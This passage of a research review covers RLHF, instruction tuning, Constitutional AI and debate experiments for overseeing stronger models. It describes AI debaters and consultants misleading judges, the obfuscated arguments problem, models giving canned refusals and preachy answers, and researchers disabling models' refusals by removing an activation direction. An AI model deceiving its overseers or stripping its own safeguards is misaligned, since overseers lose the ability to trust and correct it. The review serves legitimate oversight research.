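Another of their results doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so unstable training runs can't explain it. A reward model for this kind of assistant has to learn that a detailed answer is good for most requests and bad for dangerous ones. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. A small reward model needs a much more careful balance of data,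 so a pilot that gets the balance slightly wrong will make helpfulness and harmlessness seem harder to combine than they are.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had just reported that ordinary RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 at two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test called HellaSwag, and translating French into English. They describe this as a general effect of the training and don't exclude their largest model, which has 175 billion parameters and is larger than Anthropic's. Anthropic's large models, however, had improved on HellaSwag. The two companies used different data and training stages and asked the test questions differently, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

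OpenAI's remedy was to change the training. To the reward R described earlier, which already includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, Ouyang and colleagues added a second term:

objective = average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(z)

Here z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, π(z) is the probability the model being trained assigns to it, and γ is the weight on the second term. If RLHF makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, log π(z) falls and training counteracts the drop. In effect, the model continues to train on pretraining text while it learns what people prefer.

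This pretraining mix reduced the drop in score on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though the other three stayed somewhat below. People liked the model's answers about as much as before. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the two reading scores. Changing the training method therefore removed much of a performance loss that a researcher might have thought was an unavoidable result of alignment.

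The two companies' results agree better on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed so that larger models do worse than smaller ones. Anthropic found that RLHF raised large models' scores on it, and that the gain grew with size. OpenAI also found small but significant gains, but its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Anyone who tested only that model would have concluded that RLHF makes models slightly less truthful.

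### Instruction tuning and the wrong lesson about size

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many existing tasks, each phrased as an instruction, to teach it to follow instructions it has never seen. The method uses no human comparisons. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned 62 public datasets into instructions, with ten wordings for each. Their main model, FLAN, has 137 billion parameters.

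Wei and colleagues trained five models of different sizes on about 40 of these tasks and tested them on kinds of task left out of training, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Instruction tuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but made the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse. The researchers suggested that learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

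*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh et al., 2021) reports gains at 3 billion parameters from nearly the same method, developed at the same time, although the evidence above suggests the method isn't worth pursuing at 8 billion. The paper's 11-billion-parameter model, T0, improved on every unseen dataset in the main comparison and did about as well as FLAN overall, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

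Sanh and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Their instructions were longer and more varied than FLAN's. In one, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Their model also had a different design and was first trained to fill in words missing from the middle of a text, whereas FLAN's base model was trained only to predict what comes next.

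Sanh and colleagues didn't test the two explanations against each other, but one of their experiments makes the first look insufficient. Even with a single wording for each dataset, tuning could improve their model substantially on unseen tasks. More wordings helped further, but they can't explain why a loss became a gain. The design, the pretraining or some training setting probably mattered more. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), which compared designs using Sanh and colleagues' tasks, found that performance on unseen tasks depended heavily on one such setting, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wei and colleagues report a single learning rate and number of training steps for all their models, and those settings may have suited the largest one best.

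Google later greatly improved the recipe. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model, a relative of T0, on different collections of tasks. They compared the results on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects.

| Recipe, all on the same 3-billion-parameter model | MMLU score without worked examples | With worked examples |
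|---|---|---|
| 2021 FLAN collection | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| 2022 collection, without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Full 2022 collection | 50.3 | 52.4 |

A reversed task swaps the input and the output, so a model trained to answer questions also learns to write a question for a given answer. Without these tasks, the model lost almost all of its advantage over the 2021 recipe on questions without worked examples. With the full recipe, it outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that another group had tuned on a similarly large collection of tasks. Training on a mixture of questions with and without worked examples improved performance on both kinds, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, especially in a small model.

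They also tested whether small models run out of capacity, by training models of five sizes on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Adding training tasks kept improving performance on unseen tasks for all but the smallest model, which stopped improving before it reached the full set. If 40 tasks filled a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller models should not have gained from hundreds more. These experiments compare recipes with one another, so the direct evidence that tuning a 3-billion-parameter model beats leaving it alone still comes from Sanh and colleagues. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Wei and colleagues mistook a limit of their own recipe and base model for a limit of small models in general.

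This was a false negative, but correcting it didn't require a larger model. It also shows how misleading a single sweep across model sizes can be. Wei and colleagues tested five sizes under the same conditions and found that the effect clearly reversed between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, but the reversal didn't carry over to another family of models.

### Feedback written by models

Some newer alignment methods replace human judgments with a model's own. These methods should work better at scale because a model too weak to recognise a bad answer can't give useful feedback about it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harm without human labels for which replies were harmful. People provided 16 written principles, a few worked examples, and the usual comparisons of replies for helpfulness.

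In the first of the method's two stages, researchers give a harmful request to a model trained only to be helpful. For example, the model recommends an app when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer in light of one of the principles, and it replies that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, the new version advises against the idea. They repeat the critique and revision up to four times, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.

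The second stage is RLHF with an AI judge. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model uses one of the principles to pick the less harmful one. The researchers record the probability the judge gives to each answer. They train a reward model on 182,831 of these judgments and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning as usual. When the judge reasons in writing before choosing, it gives one answer nearly all the probability, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

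Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm, at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections and rarely gave the canned refusals that had been a problem with the earlier assistant. But too much training produced preachy answers and stock phrases of reassurance.

Bai and colleagues tested how well models of various sizes could judge answers by asking them to choose the better one in each of 438 pairs. About half the pairs were new and deliberately harder, and mainly tested subtler kinds of harm. Accuracy rose with model size, and writing out their reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate. At 52 billion parameters, accuracy approached that of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A pilot that used a small model as the judge would have trained on much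 worse labels and could easily have failed for that reason alone.

The critique step showed the opposite trend. With small models, revisions that followed a critique were less harmful than revisions written directly. With large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, and the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. A pilot on small models would therefore have overstated the step's value for large ones. Anthropic kept the step mainly because a written critique makes the model's reasoning easier to follow.

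In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied critiques on a harder task, in which OpenAI's models summarised one aspect of a text. In one example, a model was asked for the setting of a story and answered that it takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the kingdom is in a video game, and the revised answer added that the game is Minecraft.

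Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers had fewer flaws and were harder for people to fault. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their answers. Small models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without a critique, and were exceptionally bad at it when the researchers did not let them keep the original answer.

The tasks probably explain why this seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that critiques helped small models most. A model can make a harmful answer less harmful, and raise its harmlessness score, by making it blander, but it can improve a summary only by finding and correcting a real mistake. Anthropic also measured what a critique adds to a revision, whereas OpenAI measured whether revising helps at all.

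OpenAI's sweep is also harder to interpret than Anthropic's. Its five models had different pretraining data, so Saunders and colleagues ranked them by how well they predicted human-written text after fine-tuning, not by number of parameters. The training data contained more critiques of large models' answers, though the researchers think this made little difference. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental. Even for large models, critiques weren't clearly the best use of computing, because writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best one seemed to work at least as well.

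The best model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. The researchers asked labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, then had other labellers look for it. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. But the models could often classify an answer as bad without producing a critique that identified what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in larger models.

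### Constitutional AI on small models

Anthropic already had large models when it developed Constitutional AI, so the method didn't have to work in a small pilot first. Two later studies tested it on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their results give some idea of what a pilot would have found. The results are probably better than a pilot's would have been, because these models are newer than Anthropic's and likely more capable than a 2022 model of the same size.

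*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied both stages to Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta. The model criticised and revised its own answers, but the much stronger GPT-4o made the comparisons in the second stage. The study replaced the separate reward model and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, a simpler technique that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It used 5,000 comparisons, a small fraction of the number Anthropic used.

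The method made the model safer, cutting the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 71% to 42%. But the model's average score for general conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. It also began to end answers by wishing the user a great day, offering further help, and repeating the same farewells over and over.

Zhang traced the fault to the first stage. Many of the model's revised answers ended in repeated emojis, and fine-tuning on them taught it to repeat whole sentences. Zhang concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves this way and that larger ones don't have the problem. However, the study tested only one size, and a simple filter could have removed the data defect that Zhang blames.

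The loss of conversational quality could also have come from the training data rather than the model's size. Anthropic mixed helpful answers into the first stage and human comparisons of helpfulness into the second to keep the model useful. Zhang's paper describes training data that came only from harmful requests. A 52-billion-parameter model trained that way might have become less helpful too. As a pilot, this experiment was ambiguous. The method achieved its main purpose, but a cautious researcher might still have abandoned it over two problems that better data could have fixed.

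*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested only critique and revision on four models, with no training afterwards. Two were based on Meta's Llama, and the others were Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All four had learned to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers first disabled the refusals by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. They then gave each model 90 harmful requests.

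The two Llama-based models improved most. One of them, which had learned to reason at length before answering, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma and Qwen often failed to identify their first answers as harmful, and some of their critiques included ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

Disabling the refusals had damaged some models more than others, which makes the comparison less fair. On a test of everyday moral judgment, Qwen's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the Llama-based models lost less than one point. Qwen had begun to answer "no" to almost every question about whether an action was wrong. Yet it could pick out many kinds of harm in multiple-choice questions, so Chacón Menke and Phan suspect that a different wording of the critique request would have worked better. Although all four models are about the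 same size, a researcher's verdict on the method would have depended on which one they chose.

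## Early debate experiments and tests with human judges

The first debate experiment had good results. Results were disappointing in 2022, when people wrote short arguments for other people to read. A 2023 study with skilled debaters had better results, but it changed so many things at once that the cause of the improvement is hard to identify.

### A game with a few pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on an analogy with the theory of computation. Suppose the judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If someone supplies an answer with a proof, it can check problems in NP, which is probably a larger class. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly against each other, it can settle any problem in PSPACE,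 the class of problems whose memory needs are limited in the same way, however long they take to solve. For example, the debaters might disagree about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. One debater gives a total for the whole range and for each half. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total must be false too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. No computer could count through a range up to a number with 300 binary digits, but the debate would take only about 300 rounds. The proof assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether lies are harder to defend in real debates.

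"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Both debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel to the judge. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

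Much of that gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance, even though the researchers tried all nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. When the liar didn't have to commit and won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Those rates are still 15 and 11.5 points higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

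Weak play by the debaters could not have spoiled this experiment, because a search program chose their pixels, trying 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge. Some lies still worked, such as passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a dark gap that a real 8 would have filled.

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won, but the researchers give no figures.

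Neither experiment compared debate with consultancy, but a 2026 rerun of the pixel game did. It used three collections of images and a judge that saw four of the 36 squares in each image. With a fixed judge like the one from 2018, a consultant that searched harder for persuasive squares defended wrong answers more often, while debate's results stayed about the same. But debate did only slightly better than averaging the judge's guesses over many random sets of squares. When the experimenters trained the judge on the games, debate was no better than consultancy. The opponent may have helped mainly by making a naive judge harder to exploit, which is useful but a much smaller benefit than expected from the theory.

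### OpenAI's debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 to find rules that would let people who don't know a subject get correct answers from experts in it. Cross-examination was one of the team's ideas.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more serious difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false answer, and neither debater can find the mistake in it. Suppose the argument has twenty plausible steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has only a 5% chance of guessing which step is wrong. The judge can't accept the objection that some step must be wrong, because a dishonest debater could raise it against a sound argument. But if the judge requires the honest debater to identify the error, a dishonest debater who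 hides it well enough will win.

Using more skilled debaters doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since they may also be better at hiding errors. The problem may never appear in a pilot with easy questions, which would then make debate look better than it is. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem in theory, provided that small changes in the probabilities used in the reasoning don't change the answer much.

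### Written arguments that didn't help

The pilots with weak results used reading-comprehension questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story on screen, enough time to search it but not to read it.

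The workers answered some questions with only the story, some with the story and the quotations, and some with the arguments as well. In about half the questions, the wrong answer met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting one. On those questions, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% with quotations, but adding the arguments didn't raise it further (71.7%). In a later survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

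The writers had not replied to each other, which might explain the failure. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question is about an alien ship's main concern. Both answers involve delivering its passengers unharmed, but in the wrong one they are delivered to bounty hunters. The writer defending that answer infers from the ship's mention of its "masters" that they are bounty hunters, and the counter-argument is that the story contains no bounty hunters.

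The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial run and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the first arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the counter-arguments too. Judges could also abstain, and when the researchers rewarded this more, final accuracy was 66.7% without arguments and 64.7% with them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help, because raters who had read the stories gave the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average.

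These null results don't cover everything a debater does. In both studies, the main comparison was with judges who saw the same quotations without the arguments, so Parrish and colleagues were testing what arguments add for a judge who already has each side's chosen evidence and can also search the story. Choosing evidence is a large part of a debater's job, and in the first study the quotations alone raised accuracy by about five points.

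### Skilled debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but hid the stories from the judges. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but they lost a small part of their score for each extra round.

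Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

Almost everything had changed since 2022:

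| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | Same group as the debaters |
| Access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Debaters' quotations only |
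| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments and counter-arguments | 2.7 rounds on average, with questions from the judge |
| Comparison | Same quotations, no arguments | Same quotations, no arguments | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate | 71.7% (about half the questions) | 72.2% | 84% |
| Accuracy in the comparison | 73.3% (same questions) | 74.8% | 74% |

The 2023 debates were hardly longer than two turns, so length alone probably doesn't explain the better result. The difference in what the studies compared may matter more. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, and Parrish and colleagues didn't test consultancy. The results are therefore compatible, since the arguments in 2023 may have added little to the quotations, and the arguments in 2022 might have helped judges more than a lone adviser would have.

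Michael and colleagues also tested skill more directly by replacing the human debaters with OpenAI's GPT-4 while keeping human judges. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

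This fits the idea that debate helps only when the debaters are good, but the evidence is thin. Debate was 10 points better than consultancy with human debaters and 2 points worse with GPT-4. That 12-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the experiment, and the participants changed over time. Debater skill is a plausible cause of the better result in 2023, but these experiments can't separate it from other causes. Khan and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied debater strength deliberately.

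### The same debates with human and AI judges

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) noted that the 2023 result covered only one kind of task, and that models had so far been poor at both debating and judging. Poor AI judges are a problem for pilot studies because researchers often use a model in place of a person to save time and money. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collecting 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

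The debates covered 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters' advantage came from greater knowledge and ability, since there was no hidden text.

To control for prior belief, the researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound, and kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly balanced. Each person then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded early research and then gave up on the idea. People chose again after reading a debate about them, so the researchers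 could compare the two choices and distinguish what people learned from what they already believed.

Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, but the debate group finished only about 9 points ahead because it had started about 10 points lower.

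The 16-point gain is also probably an overestimate. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates and answered again before discussing them with other judges. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, 58 of 324 people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 10 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. The discussions made little difference.

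It is less clear whether people learned anything they could apply to other questions. Another 89 people read a debate and answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

The AI judges already knew many of the facts and had less to gain from reading a debate. To imitate the human groups, the researchers also ran each model with instructions to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate. The last column averages the results for the two assigned beliefs.

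| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group | 41.3% → 57.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
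| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% |

The paper's title is too sweeping. Five of the changes for models were statistically significant, and three of those were improvements. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Two small open models got significantly worse, Gemma without an assigned belief and Qwen with one. Most of the larger models were also still more accurate than people after a debate, because they had started far ahead.

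The results with assigned beliefs are hard to interpret. When assigned the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled this conflict.

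The small models' more basic fault was that they favoured whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order, but panels of seven copies of it were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

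A pilot with Gemma as its only judge would have suggested that debate makes judges worse, even though human judges improved on debates from the same set. Stronger debaters might not have fixed this, since the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was already far more capable than Gemma. The result shows that Gemma can't use these debates, but is weak evidence about whether a person could.

The failure matters more if developers plan to use AI judges in the finished system. Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, and suggested training a model to predict their verdicts. Such a model's errors would count against debate as a practical method. But it would have learned from human verdicts, whereas Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges instructions but no training in judging debates.

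## Debate between models of different strength

Irving and colleagues designed debate for debaters far more capable than the judge. If it works as they hoped, judges should become more accurate as debaters get stronger. People often shorten this to "debate improves with scale", which doesn't distinguish between the strength of the debaters, the strength of the judge and the gap between them. Keeping human judges but using a stronger model to debate widens the gap. Upgrading an AI judge while keeping the same debaters narrows it. Repeating a pilot with larger models in every role strengthens both the debaters and the judge, and may leave the gap unchanged.

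Any two of these quantities determine the third, so no experiment can change one and hold the other two fixed. A researcher can at best test several debaters with several judges. The gap between debaters and judge can be in information, as when the debaters have read a story that the judge can't see, or in ability.

Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024) both varied the debaters and the judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used many models in both roles, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five fixed pairs. None of the four studies trained its debaters to win debates.

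| Study | Debaters | AI judges | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 20 versions of four models | GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models | The story |
| Kenton and colleagues, main tests | One model | Four models | The article on three tasks; usually ability on the rest |
| Kenton and colleagues, debater test | Five versions of four models | Two models | The article on three tasks |
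| Engels and colleagues | A wide range of models | The same range | Ability, in some pairs |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five models | Five models, each with one debater | Ability |

### Stronger debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues used the same collection of science-fiction stories as the earlier studies with human debaters, and hid the text from the judge. To get debaters of different strength, they used different models and two methods of improving a model's arguments. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. In critique-and-refinement, another model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. Best-of-N helped more than critique-and-refinement, but the choice of underlying model had the largest effect.

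A full tournament among 20 debaters would need 190 pairings, so the researchers ran a Swiss tournament, as chess organisers do, in which each debater met only four opponents. They then looked for the Elo ratings that best predicted the 80 resulting win rates. They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for correct answers (C) and incorrect ones (I). The chance that debater 1, with the correct answer, beats debater 2 is

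P(correct side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400))

When a debater faces a copy of itself, this is also the judge's expected accuracy, and it depends only on the difference C − I. A difference of 100 points means 64% accuracy, and 200 points means 76%. Because both copies improve when debaters become more persuasive, the judge becomes more accurate only if debaters improve more at defending true answers than false ones.

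In this experiment, the advantage of having the correct answer grew with a debater's overall rating. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when the debates were between copies of a stronger debater. The trend also held for judges whose preferences had not been used to select the arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

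The 21 people who judged the final debates made most of their mistakes because the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. This suggests that a stronger debater would have helped them more. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. AI judges were right 54% of the time and people 78%, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell as consultants became more persuasive. Some of that fall is arithmetic. If c is the share of honest consultants who persuade the judge and w is the share of dishonest ones who do,

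accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

Suppose c is 90% and w is 40%, which gives 75% accuracy. If better consultants raise these to 95% and 70%, accuracy drops to 62.5%. In the experiment, extra attempts raised w more than c. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for incorrect ones.

The trend for debate is encouraging, but the judge in the main experiment was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the strongest debater. The judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. A debater's strength may also have been largely skill at finding the right passage. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones. AI judges became more accurate when they saw only the quotations and less accurate when they saw only the arguments. Parrish and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when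 quotations helped people but arguments did not.

### When the judge can see the whole question

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held more widely, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images.

Kenton and colleagues varied debater strength by using four models, and also running the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with best-of-4 sampling. Each debater gave only an opening argument. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, stronger debaters led to higher accuracy on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't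 clearly grow with strength as it had in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect relatively small.

The short format probably doesn't explain the weaker trend, since cutting the main debates from three turns to one made no significant difference. But the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater, so their arguments could add little when it had the same information they did.

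The main tests varied the judge and kept Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than when it answered the question directly (p = 0.037). For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant. Gemma 7B did better without the debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. This is probably because a judge gains nothing from a debate if it can't follow the argument or already knows as much as the debaters. Debate might still help judges between these extremes, but the evidence is thin, since it rests mainly on one modest p-value among many comparisons.

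When the article was hidden from the judges, debate had a clearer lead over unaided answers for every judge except Gemma, but all the judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning may be partly to blame, because it trains models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. If so, a little training in judging could improve the results without a larger model.

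Consultancy artificially forces the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time. When the adviser instead chose its own answer, it chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at catching wrong choices, though they also rejected more right ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile in training, because approving a persuasive mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

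### Stronger judges

Engels and colleagues separated the two roles more systematically. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater trying to mislead one, then compared both with its general ability. For general ability they used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between models' answers. They expected skill in a role to stay flat until a model understands the task, then rise steadily, and finally level off:

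- below a general ability of g₁: skill = E₁
- between g₁ and g₂: skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- above g₂: skill = E₂

The slope α is how much skill a model gains for each extra point of general ability. On TruthfulQA, the slope was positive for judges and close to zero for debaters. More capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters didn't help or mislead them more. Engels and colleagues saw a similar pattern on logic problems and on the science-fiction stories. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles, the lines for judges and debaters were both mostly flat.

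Judge accuracy stayed flat as debaters got stronger, which eases the worry that a very persuasive model will overwhelm its judge but does not support the stronger claim that better debaters make judges more accurate. On the stories, this result is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Khan and colleagues, who saw a clear benefit from stronger debaters.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how likely a weak model is to oversee a strong one successfully through a chain, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then judges the next. They chose the number of links that gave the chain the best chance of success. For a gap of 400 points in general Elo, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the estimated chance of success in debate was 51.7%. It fell towards 50% as the gap widened.

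Three other oversight games scored much lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%. Most of debate's lead may arise because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all single debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates also assume that the fitted linear trends continue for models stronger than any tested.

### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues moved to tasks where the judge sees the whole problem but may not be able to solve it. A stronger model writes a solution, and a second copy of that model acts as critic and decides whether to agree. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same company judges whether the solution is right. The study compares this debate with a version of consultancy in which the adviser defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it has judged to be wrong.

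*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026 update) scores judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%. The table gives the scores from this update, which added mathematics to the original logic and coding tasks.

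| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
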